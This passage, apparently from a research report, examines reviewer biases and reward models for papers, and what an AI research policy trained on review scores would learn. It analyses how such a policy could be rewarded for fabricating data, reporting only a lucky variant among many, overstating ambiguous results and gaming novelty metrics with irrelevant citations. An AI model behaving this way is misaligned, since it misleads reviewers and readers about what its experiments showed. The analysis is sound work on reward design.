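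A policy in training doesn't face this risk. It has no career, and nobody publishes its thousands of drafts or tries to build on them, so the last term is zero and only the chance that the scorer detects fabrication remains. The policy may have learned from its training text that fabrication is wrong, and may often report its results honestly for that reason. But a reward based only on the paper doesn't reinforce that honesty, and it encourages fabrication whenever invented results look better than real ones.

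The deterrent returns when a person submits a finished paper under their own name. At ICLR, even rejected papers eventually carry their authors' names, so someone who submits fabricated work risks embarrassment. This gives people a reason to check an AI system's work before submitting it, if they know enough to do so. Others may accept the risk, and Luo and colleagues warn that the acceptance of AI-generated papers encourages unscrupulous researchers to submit many questionable ones under their own names to lengthen their CVs. Even careful checks come after training, too late to affect the rewards used to train the system.

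Reviewers also rely on authors to know what they did. If a reviewer asks a human author why a paper uses only four datasets, the author can usually remember the reason or look it up. An AI system can write an equally convincing answer even if it has no record of the decision, so its reply is evidence about the experiment only if someone can compare it with the logs.

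## Reviewers' preference for positive and expected results

Although reviewers take most reported results on trust, the results can affect the score. Three experiments measured this by giving reviewers the same study with different results. In one, the result either agreed or disagreed with a theory the reviewers favoured. In the other two, the study found either an effect or no effect (a null result).

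### A result that contradicted the reviewers' theory

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and 67 returned reviews. The journal promoted behaviourist psychology, which uses rewards to change people's behaviour. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it. Critics of behaviourism thought children do lose interest, and behaviourists denied it.

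Every version had the same introduction and methods. The positive version supported the behaviourists. For the negative version, Mahoney swapped the data of the rewarded children with those of children who only had access to the activities. Other reviewers received either no results or ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them for or against behaviourism. The table gives the mean ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

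| Version | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Negative results | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Reviewers rated identical methods 1.8 points higher when the results supported their theory, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. The gap was also about 0.8 standard deviations for recommendations, and about 1.0 for contribution. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only 12 to 14 reviewers. Methods ratings differed significantly between the positive and negative versions, but a test across all five versions found no significant difference.

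The last column of the table concerns a misprint that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the methods section, the researchers had split eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Three of the 12 reviewers who read positive results noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who read negative results.

Swapping the data made the evidence equally strong in both versions, so weaker data does not explain the negative version's lower ratings. Reviewers might reasonably look harder for mistakes when a result conflicts with what they know, but if they do, mistakes in papers with welcome results are more likely to go unnoticed.

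Reviewers gave the lowest recommendations to manuscripts with ambiguous results, and the accompanying discussion made no significant difference. A policy trained on scores like these would therefore be rewarded for making ambiguous results look clear. Among reviewers who saw clear results, the rating for methods correlated with the recommendation at 0.94. Mahoney suggests a halo effect. If so, a welcome result could lift an unsound paper above a minimum soundness score.

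### A null result in a medical trial

The orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold and his team ran a larger experiment in 2008 and 2009 with reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. They invented a trial in which every patient received antibiotics before surgery and half received them for another 24 hours afterwards. They wrote a positive version, in which one treatment had an advantage, and a null version, in which neither clearly did better. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, surgeons were still debating which treatment to use, and the team chose the question so that either answer would matter to patients. Reviewers knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but not which one it was.

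Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review. Among them, 97.3% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the null version. Reviewers also gave the methods section a higher average score in the positive version (8.24) than in the null version (7.53), although the two sections were identical. The preference was much stronger at one journal, where 98% recommended the positive version and 71% the null version. At the other, the figures were 97% and 90%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

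Both manuscripts contained the same five deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version, or about 8% and 17% of them. At those rates, the chance that three independent reviewers would all miss a given error is 77% in the positive version and 57% in the null version. A positive result therefore raises a flawed paper's scores and makes reviewers less likely to find its flaws.

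### Economists and statistical significance

In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 researchers from leading economics departments to judge short descriptions of studies. Each researcher saw four descriptions, each randomly assigned to report either a large, statistically significant effect or one close to zero. For example, an $8,000 grant for students from low-income families raised the share who completed a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points. Both versions had the same sample size and the same standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty.

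The economists judged studies with null results 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published in a named journal, a reduction of about a quarter. They also rated these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower for quality and 0.33 lower for importance. Journal editors and highly cited researchers penalized null results about as much as PhD students did.

In a follow-up, 95 graduate students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had estimated its effect. They rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise, even though the standard errors were the same. Some may have judged precision relative to the size of the effect, and by that measure a smaller estimate with the same standard error is less precise. But Chopra and colleagues suggest that many researchers use statistical significance as a shortcut for judging a study. In the main experiment, null results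 also lost more in quality ratings when the description gave a *p*-value, which shows directly whether a result is significant, instead of a standard error.

These were quick judgments of hypothetical studies, and only 3.4% of the economists invited took part. The preference may also be weaker in some real settings. *Metascience on Peer Review* describes an experiment in a conference's review process that varied the statistical significance of a study's main result. Earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects, according to the magazine Discover.

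In machine learning, a positive result usually means that a new method beats earlier ones on a benchmark. Reviewers there may penalize null results more or less than psychologists, surgeons and economists do, so the effect sizes from those fields may not carry over. NeurIPS sets a high bar for negative results, which suggests that there is some penalty in machine learning too.

### When a null result deserves a lower score

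A null result can be less informative than a positive one. The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant effect if the effect is real. Suppose that a method has an even chance of working before the experiment, and that an ineffective method has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. If the power is *w*, the probability that the method works after each result is

$$P(\text{works}\mid\text{null})=\frac{1-w}{(1-w)+0.95},\qquad P(\text{works}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{w}{w+0.05}$$

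| Power | After a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

With 20% power, a null result hardly changes the original 50% probability that the hypothesis is true, so a reviewer could fairly give it a low score for contribution. With 95% power, null and positive results are equally informative. But low power is a flaw in the design that also makes a positive result less convincing, so it cannot justify giving identical methods a lower score because the result was null.

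Low statistical power could explain part of the penalty the economists applied. In the student grants example, some descriptions included an expert forecast of 5.7 points, about twice the standard error. If that were the true effect, the study would produce a significant result only about half the time.

A null result also teaches little if nobody expected an effect. Many possible changes to a machine learning method would not improve it, so a report of one failure is useful mainly if other researchers would otherwise have tried the same change. It can also be hard to tell whether a method failed because the idea was bad or because its authors made a programming mistake or chose poor settings. The same doubt applies to positive results, since a new method can look good because its authors ran the older method with poor settings.

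The experiments partly ruled out these explanations. Mahoney's reviewers rated the topic about equally relevant whether the results were positive or negative (5.2 and 4.9 out of 6). Chopra and colleagues tested whether economists penalized null results for being unsurprising. A null result is more surprising when experts have predicted a large effect, so the penalty should have been smaller in that case, but it was 6.3 points larger than when there was no forecast.

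Another possibility is that economists expected an effect and took its absence as a sign of a poor study. If so, the penalty should have shrunk when experts had predicted no effect, but it did not clearly change. This test was imprecise, and the data are compatible with a penalty anywhere from 3 points smaller to 6.7 points larger.

### Editors and unsubmitted papers

Evidence is mixed on whether journals publish more positive results, as they might if reviewers prefer them. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002) followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. The journal published 20.4% of those with positive results and 15.0% of those with negative results. After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96.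 The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes a bias large enough to nearly double the odds.

Much of the imbalance in published results could arise before peer review. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 20,000 test results from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal. Unusually many results in the first submissions were only just significant, which suggests that authors had tried different analyses or withheld weaker results. Some of the papers may already have been reviewed at other journals.

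At this journal, papers that editors rejected without review contained more results just significant at the 10% level than papers they sent to reviewers. Reviewers, by contrast, gave more favourable recommendations to papers with marginally significant results, although the evidence for this was weaker. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, and accepted and rejected papers had similar patterns of significance. Brodeur and colleagues caution that papers with marginally significant results may also differ in other ways. A developer who trains only on reviewers' scores would pick up the reviewers' preference because the editors' decisions would no longer offset it.

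Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed 143 economists, about 30% of whom had abandoned a study or withheld a paper within the past five years after finding a null result. About half had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they had tried. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study that followed 221 proposals for survey experiments. Strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published, so much of the gap existed before submission.

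Authors may withhold null results because they expect reviewers to dislike them. In the survey, economists who thought editors and reviewers cared more about statistical significance were more likely to have abandoned or withheld a study. A policy trained on review scores would have the same incentive, because it would write the papers and be rewarded for their scores.

### Papers reviewed before the results exist

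Registered reports remove much of this incentive. TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines* describe two stages of review. Reviewers assess the methods and planned analyses before the research begins, and the full manuscript after it is done. A journal that accepts the plan commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results*, a 2021 paper on psychology, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Each paper's first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that such high rates are inconsistent with the field's notoriously low power. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need an average power of 96% to produce 96% positive results with honest reporting. If half the hypotheses were true and the power were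 80%, about 43% of results would be positive, close to the rate in registered reports.

Reviewers' preferences may explain only part of the gap. Registered reports also give authors less reason to withhold a null result or search for a significant one, and authors may choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure about. Some evidence suggests that the lower rate does not reflect poorer work. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* compared registered reports with articles from the same lead authors and journals, and found preliminary evidence that the registered reports were more rigorous.

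Publishing a study's plan in advance, called preregistration, may not counter the preference for positive results if reviewers still see the results before deciding. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to earlier research, the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results.

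The reviewers in Mahoney's experiment who saw no results were much like reviewers assessing a research plan. Their average recommendation was 3.4, about the same as for the version with positive results, although several complained about judging an incomplete paper. Developers might therefore consider scoring a research plan before the policy has results to report.

### Twenty variants of an ineffective method

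Suppose that an AI agent tests 20 variants of a method that does not work, and that each has a 5% chance of producing a significant result by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one positive result is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

If an agent tests 20 variants of a method and one succeeds, it could describe all 20 and conclude that a single success is about what chance would produce. It could also report only the successful variant, which would mislead readers about whether the method works even though the numbers are real.

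Say that reviewers give a positive result a 6 and a null result a 4. The full report gets a 4. An agent that reports only a successful variant, and reports a null result if there is none, can expect these scores:

| Variants tested | Chance of at least one positive result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.10 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.45 |
| 20 | 64% | 5.28 |
| 60 | 95% | 5.91 |

The method is equally useless in every row, but the expected score rises with the number of attempts. Training on this reward would favour repeated testing and selective reporting over accurate reporting.

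Reviewers who knew about all 20 tests could require a significance level of 0.25% for each variant instead of 5%, which would bring the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. But if they see only one test, they have no reason to apply the stricter threshold. If they initially gave the method an even chance of working, the positive result might lead them to put that chance above 90%. The correct figure is 1/(1 + 0.64), or 61%, if a working method would almost certainly have produced at least one success in 20 attempts.

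Variants that share data or code tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a false positive less likely than in this example. But some researchers may claim an improvement whenever a new method scores higher than the old one on a benchmark, without testing for significance. An ineffective variant would then score higher about half the time, and an agent with 20 independent attempts would almost always have an improvement to report.

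## Reviewers' response to novelty and to good writing

Besides preferring positive results, reviewers may prefer conventional ideas and polished writing. They seem to mark down very novel research plans, but there is little sign that they mark down novel papers that already have results. Better writing raises ratings, at least when experts read quickly, and some of that increase is deserved.

### Novel grant proposals

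In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine diseases. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who had written them.

Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A librarian chose the keywords from the standard list used to index medical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of them were new, its novelty would be 9%.

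The most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one (standard error 0.64), after adjusting for the evaluator, the topic, the applicant's record and features of the text. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a small increase in novelty was associated with higher scores.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers to proposals at random but did not randomize novelty, so they could not rule out that very novel projects are less promising on average, although adding further controls did not shrink the penalty. The estimate also rests on 689 evaluations of only about 50 proposals. Without adjustment, the correlation between novelty and scores was only −0.03, which implies a gap of about 0.3 points between the least and most novel proposals.

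The random assignment shows that evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. Those furthest from a proposal's subject scored it about 0.9 points higher than those closest to it, perhaps because specialists notice more problems. However, proposals that were unfamiliar to the whole field seem to have received lower scores.

### Delayed recognition of novel papers

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined what happens to novel work after publication. They count a paper as novel if it cites two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair adds to the paper's score:

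$$\text{Novelty}=\sum_{\text{new pairs}\ (i,j)}\left(1-\cos_{ij}\right)$$

The term cos_ij is close to 1 if other papers tend to cite journals *i* and *j* alongside the same third journals, and 0 if they never do. Pairs from distant fields therefore count for more. Of about 660,000 papers published in 2001, 89% had no new pairs and so scored zero.

Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited, but less likely to be there in the first few years. They were cited especially often in fields other than their own. Novel papers typically appeared in journals with lower Impact Factors (a measure of a journal's average citations) than Wang and colleagues expected.

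One example is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put an automatic slicing device inside an electron microscope to image tissue layer by layer. The method helped revive hopes of mapping the human brain, but the paper was not among the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

These data include no review scores, so they do not show that reviewers undervalued the papers. Authors may instead have chosen to send unusual work to less prominent journals. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) reports that more novel papers also spend longer at journals before publication, but that could be because editors struggle to find qualified reviewers for them.

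Delayed recognition can make citations a misleading test of review scores. Reviewers who correctly give a novel paper a high score may look wrong if its citations are counted too early. Even the seven years that Cortes and Lawrence allowed would have been too short for Denk and Horstmann's paper.

### Novel submissions to 49 journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, had data on rejected papers as well as published ones. They studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and to 47 physical science journals. They also used pairs of cited journals, but measured how unusual each pair was instead of whether it was new:

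$$z=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation of expected}}$$

Here "observed" is the number of papers that cite both journals, and "expected" is the average number in simulations that shuffle citations at random. A paper's novelty depends on its more unusual pairs (the 10th percentile of its *z*-scores), and its conventionality depends on its median pair. A paper can score well on both if most of its pairs are common and a few are unusual.

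The journals' average acceptance rate was 32%. They accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Conventionality had a larger effect, and they accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth.

The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. They sent more of the novel papers out for review, and when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, their acceptance rate was 7 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of papers than for the least novel fifth. Reviewers' own recommendations hardly depended on novelty, although reviewers for the physical science journals slightly favoured it. A reward based on review scores would leave out the editors' choices, so this study suggests it would be roughly neutral towards novelty.

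Many rejected papers are missing from the data because Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published version to calculate novelty. At *Cell*, they could not trace 46% of the rejected submissions. If very novel papers were especially likely to remain unpublished after rejection, the journals would look more welcoming to novelty than they were.

### Why the findings differ

| Study | Work assessed | What counts as novel |
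|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Research plans | A large share of keyword pairs new to the literature |
| Wang and colleagues | Published papers | Pairs of journals that nobody had cited together before |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Submitted papers with results | Pairs of journals that researchers rarely cite together |

The measures can disagree about the same paper. Suppose 40 papers cite both a physics journal and a neuroscience journal, but random citation would produce 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The *z*-score is −6, so Teplitskiy and colleagues would treat the pair as very unusual, but Wang and colleagues would give it no credit because the pair is not new. All three measures would miss a new argument built from familiar sources.

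This may explain part of the conflict. A proposal has a high share of new keyword pairs only if much of it is unfamiliar. On the journals' measures, such a proposal would probably score high on novelty but low on conventionality, and the journals accepted unconventional papers much less often. Evaluators may welcome a few unusual combinations in otherwise familiar work but resist work that is unfamiliar throughout. However, conventionality affected editors' decisions more than reviewers' recommendations, so this only partly explains reviewers' behavior at best.

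The other important difference is that the journals' reviewers could see results. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which scientists value research that changes their beliefs. In that model, the most valuable ideas are ones that reviewers currently doubt, and a proposal has no results to overcome the doubt.

Suppose a reviewer gives a familiar idea a 60% chance of being right and a novel idea a 10% chance. A study of either has 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive.

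| | Familiar idea | Novel idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the idea is right, before the study | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a positive result | 50% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the idea is right, after a positive result | 96% | 64% |
| Change in belief after a positive result | 36 points | 54 points |
| Chance of a positive result × change in belief | 18 points | 7 points |

If both studies succeed, the novel one changes the reviewer's mind more. Before they are done, though, the reviewer has more reason to favor the familiar one, because it is four times as likely to succeed. A reviewer with no prejudice against new ideas could therefore prefer the familiar proposal and the novel paper. This model fits the evidence, but the two studies that supply the evidence also differ in their fields and measures, so comparing them cannot confirm the model.

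This complicates scoring research plans before the results exist, because reviewers would judge novel ideas when they have the most reason to doubt them.

### Edited and unedited economics papers

*Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023) tested whether better writing makes experts think better of the research. The study used 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand. Two professional editors spent a total of about six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction. They reorganized passages, cut unnecessary words and replaced others with simpler ones, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed.

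Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None saw both versions of a paper or knew that some had been edited. They rated the edited versions 0.2 standard deviations better (0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10) and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. A separate group of writing experts rated the edited versions 0.6 standard deviations better written. The gains were largest for papers that were originally badly written.

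The economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to a first screening than to a full review. A reviewer who studies the methods for two hours may depend less on the introduction. Lines and Ross worked for the company that did the editing, so they had an interest in the result. Armstrong's 1980 experiment, the only earlier one of this kind that Feld and colleagues know of, had the opposite result, with experts giving lower ratings to papers with better-written conclusions. It used only four papers, and Armstrong rewrote the conclusions himself.

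The medical school's evaluators may also have responded to presentation. After the same adjustments as for novelty, proposals that began with an introductory section scored 1.85 points higher than the others. The introductions were not randomly assigned, so the difference may partly reflect better-prepared applicants.

### An irrelevant equation

Presentation can impress readers without making anything clearer. In Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012), 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the research in two published abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Eriksson had given one abstract an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense there, but participants tended to rate that abstract higher.

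A blog post from the University of Waikato breaks down the results by field. The equation impressed readers from the humanities, social sciences and education. Those with a background in mathematics or science gave the altered abstract slightly lower ratings, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Machine learning reviewers usually know enough mathematics to recognize a meaningless equation in an abstract. They may be easier to impress with a long derivation outside their specialty, or one they have no time to check. Eriksson's experiment did not test this.

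### Clarity as a virtue and as a signal

Reviewers are often right to give credit for good writing. In a clear paper, readers can find the main claim, see how the experiment tests it and use the method themselves. They can also spot mistakes more easily, so clear writing should sometimes lower a paper's score. Clear prose is useful in these ways even if a language model wrote it.

Reviewers may also treat good writing as a sign of qualities they cannot see. An author who defines every term and labels every graph has probably been careful with the data too. At NeurIPS 2014, reviewers' confidence, which may partly reflect a paper's clarity, predicted citations. But good writing is evidence of careful research only if careful researchers are more likely than careless ones to produce polished papers.

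Suppose that half of all papers report careful research. The table shows what a reviewer could infer from polished writing in three situations.

| Situation | Careful papers that are polished | Careless papers that are polished | Chance that a polished paper is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Polish is cheap and everyone uses it | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Polish is cheap and careless authors use it more | 60% | 80% | 43% |

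Once polishing a paper takes little effort, polished writing is no longer a sign of careful work if all authors polish equally, and it becomes a bad sign if careless authors polish more.

### Writing complexity in papers written with language models

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a reversal of this kind in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied preprints posted between January 2023 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover most of the sciences and social sciences. They used the word choice in each abstract to estimate whether the paper was written with a language model's help, and measured the complexity of the writing with a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word.

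Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers with no sign of language model use, those with more complex writing were more likely to have passed peer review and been published by June 2024. The relationship was reversed among papers with signs of language model use. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern, as did publication rates when the team looked at promotional language instead of complexity.

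Complexity is different from clarity, however. Feld's editors chose simpler words, which would usually lower a paper's complexity score, but the economists' ratings rose. In papers written without a language model, complex prose may be more common when the subject is technical or the authors are experienced.

ICLR reviewers gave lower scores to model-assisted papers whose prose was more fluent and complex, so the scores don't show that such prose fools reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that it often disguises weak research, and reviewers may have noticed the weak research or disliked the style. Researchers with weaker papers may also have relied more on language models, and the detection method misses papers in which the model's text was heavily edited. The data predate today's much more capable models, so the pattern may have changed.

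Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) find in *Bridging Language Barriers* that native and non-native English speakers now use a more similar range of vocabulary in their papers. This is probably fairer to researchers who write in a second language, since their prose was never a good guide to the quality of their experiments, but it also leaves reviewers with one less clue about how carefully the authors worked.

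A language model writes all of a policy's drafts, so how polished they are is almost no evidence of how carefully the experiments were done. It is reasonable to reward a paper for being easy to read and check, but not to reward it further on the grounds that good writers tend to be careful researchers.

### Effects on a policy

A penalty for very novel plans would narrow the range of ideas that a policy tries. When reviewers reject a researcher's unusual proposal, the researcher may persist, and others will have unusual ideas too, but training changes the single source of all the policy's ideas. Suppose a fifth of a policy's plans are very novel, and each round of training cuts the odds of producing one by 10%. After 20 rounds, only about 3% of its plans are very novel. The policy then rarely proposes even the novel plans that reviewers would have liked, so training has few chances to reverse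 the change.

Developers could try to compensate by adding a measure of novelty to the reward. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving evaluators such a measure, but a policy could easily exploit it. Denk and Horstmann's paper ranked in the top 1% of its field for novelty because its references included nine new pairs of journals, all involving *Nature Materials*. A policy could raise its novelty score just as much by citing one irrelevant paper from a distant field.

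Scoring finished papers should narrow the range of ideas less than scoring proposals would, since reviewers seem roughly neutral towards novelty once they can see results. But if surprising results get higher scores, a policy can raise its score by inventing data that produce them.

Reviewers' preference for good writing rewards a policy for working on its prose. This is useful while the prose is hard to follow, but a policy that already writes clearly may have little more to gain from clarity itself. IJCAI reviewers gave little extra credit for writing that was better than adequate, and editing helped the worst-written economics papers most.

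A policy trained on review scores can raise its reward with better framing, a more confident abstract or a more impressive-looking derivation. If it writes several drafts about the same experiment, only presentation or chance can make one score higher than another. Even when the experiments differ, presentation may affect scores more than substance does. Suppose that differences in substance give the drafts' expected ratings a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that independent differences in presentation contribute a standard deviation of 0.4 points, about the size of the editing effect in economics. Presentation would then account for 64% of the variance in expected ratings, and training would mostly teach the policy how to present its work.

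## What models learn when they are trained to predict review scores

Developers train a reward model on past papers and their review scores, but the training data doesn't include the reviewers' reasons. The model learns to rely on whatever features of a paper help predict its score, which may include a well-designed experiment but also the number of words. Surface properties like word count, which predict a score without making the research better, are called shortcut features.

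### How developers fit these models

Each training example pairs the text of a paper, *x*, with a target, *y*, such as its rating. A loss function measures how far the model's prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, used the squared error to fit models that predict criterion scores. If *g*(*x*) is the prediction and μ(*x*) is the average rating that reviewers would give a paper with the text *x*, the expected squared error is

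$$E\big[(y-g(x))^2\big]=E\big[(y-\mu(x))^2\big]+E\big[(g(x)-\mu(x))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right comes from disagreement between reviewers, and no model can reduce it. The second is zero when the model predicts the average rating μ(*x*) exactly. Individual opinions therefore average out, as they do when several reviewers score one paper, but any preference that most reviewers share remains in μ(*x*).

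The target can also be the final decision. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, fine-tuned language models to answer "Accept" or "Reject" after a paper, and turned the probabilities of the two words into one number:

$$p=\frac{P(\text{Accept}\mid x)}{P(\text{Accept}\mid x)+P(\text{Reject}\mid x)}$$

If *p* is the predicted probability of acceptance, the loss is essentially −log *p* for an accepted paper and −log(1 − *p*) for a rejected one, so confident wrong predictions get the largest loss. Weng and colleagues chose a third target for CycleReviewer, the reward model in CycleResearcher. They trained it on 4,189 ICLR 2024 papers to write whole reviews, including the scores.

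None of these losses depends on how the model arrives at its prediction, so a model that counts pages gets the same loss as one that checks proofs if both predict the scores equally well.

### PeerRead and the first acceptance models

PeerRead was the first public collection of peer reviews for research. Kang and colleagues gathered 14,784 papers and trained models on some of them to predict acceptance from 22 simple features and the words of the abstract. Their best model correctly predicted the decisions for 65.3% of ICLR 2017 papers, compared with 57.6% for always predicting rejection.

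They then removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. For ICLR, removing the feature for having an appendix lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Removing either the number of theorems or the number of equations lowered it by 3.8 points, removing whether the abstract contained the phrase "state of the art" lowered it by 3.5, and removing the number of recent references lowered it by 2.5. In a larger set of papers from arXiv, removing title length lowered accuracy by 1.0 point.

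The ICLR figures are very imprecise because Kang and colleagues set aside only 5% of their papers for testing. For ICLR that is about 21 papers, and the model's advantage over rejecting every paper amounts to about two of them. On the much larger arXiv test set, the gain was between 0.5 and 6.8 points, depending on the field. Kang and colleagues said that their models could not assess the quality of the work, and that the features might either accompany strong papers or bias reviewers.

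PeerRead also has 275 reviews from the ACL 2017 conference with separate scores for each criterion. The overall recommendation had a correlation of 0.59 with substance, which on that form meant the amount of work rather than its quality, 0.42 with clarity, and 0.01 with soundness. Authors and reviewers volunteered these reviews and most of the papers were accepted, so the sample may contain few unsound papers. Still, a model trained on these recommendations would improve its predictions much more by learning to estimate the amount of work in a paper than by learning to judge whether the work was correct.

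### What simple features predict now

Konan and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data, using 24,888 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, excluding 2024, and 83,656 machine learning papers from arXiv. Half the papers in each set were accepted, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A logistic regression on countable features predicted acceptance with 61.1% accuracy on ICLR and 62.5% on arXiv.

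The table gives the weights of some of these features. A weight is the change in the log-odds of acceptance when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Weight, ICLR | Weight, arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Paper length | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| References to figures, per page | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| References to appendices, per page | +0.13 | +0.10 |
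| Mentions an ablation (a test that removes one part of a method) | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Mathematical notation | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Uses of the word "novel" | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Mentions a limitation | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Sentence length | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Length is by far the strongest feature. A paper one standard deviation longer than another has about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance. Calling a paper novel makes little difference, and admitting a limitation is associated with slightly lower odds.

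Some of the weight on length may come from the review process. The ICLR papers are the last versions before the decision, so they include changes authors made in reply to reviewers. Authors with encouraging reviews have more reason to add the experiments reviewers ask for, so a longer paper could be partly a result of good scores. Many of the accepted arXiv papers are also versions that authors uploaded after review.

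### What the trained models add

Konan and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One gets a paper's text without its figures, and the other gets images of the paper's pages.

| Method | Accuracy, ICLR | Accuracy, arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Simple features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Best prompted general-purpose model | 65.6% | 68.5% |
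| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

On ICLR, the simple features alone beat guessing by 11 points, and the best model beats it by 18. The seven-point difference could come from a better grasp of the research, subtler surface features, or both. Adding the simple features to the models' input did not help the image model and improved the text model by less than a point, probably because the models had already picked them up from the paper. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since PaperScorer was right about nearly 90% of papers in the AAAI conference template, where accepted and rejected papers were equally long.

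These accuracies need a ceiling to compare them with, because the decisions are partly chance. Suppose that each paper has its own probability *p* of acceptance, that the average is *m*, and that a model knows *p* for every paper. On a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, its best possible accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac{E|p-m|}{4m(1-m)}$$

Konan and colleagues use the NeurIPS experiments to estimate this ceiling at 80.2%, which they treat as a rough guide. The estimate is probably a little high, because their disagreement rate of 23% includes withdrawn papers, while their acceptance rate of 26% fits the 2021 experiment only if withdrawn papers are excluded. Excluding them from both figures lowers the ceiling to about 76%.

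The same counts show how well one committee's decisions predict another's. In 2021, the second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first accepted and rejected 82% of those that the first rejected, an average of 66%. PaperScorer's 68.3% is slightly higher, but this is not evidence that it judges papers better than a committee does. The two figures come from different papers, and a committee's decisions include random error, which is much less in a model that has averaged over thousands of decisions. A model can therefore match the committee without understanding the papers as well.

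The 77.5% accuracy on arXiv papers matches the revised ceiling, which suggests that this task is easier than predicting one committee's decision. Because nobody publishes a list of rejected arXiv papers, Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings. Some of these papers may never have been submitted. The model trained on arXiv papers correctly classified only 60.7% of the ICLR papers, roughly what the simple features achieved.

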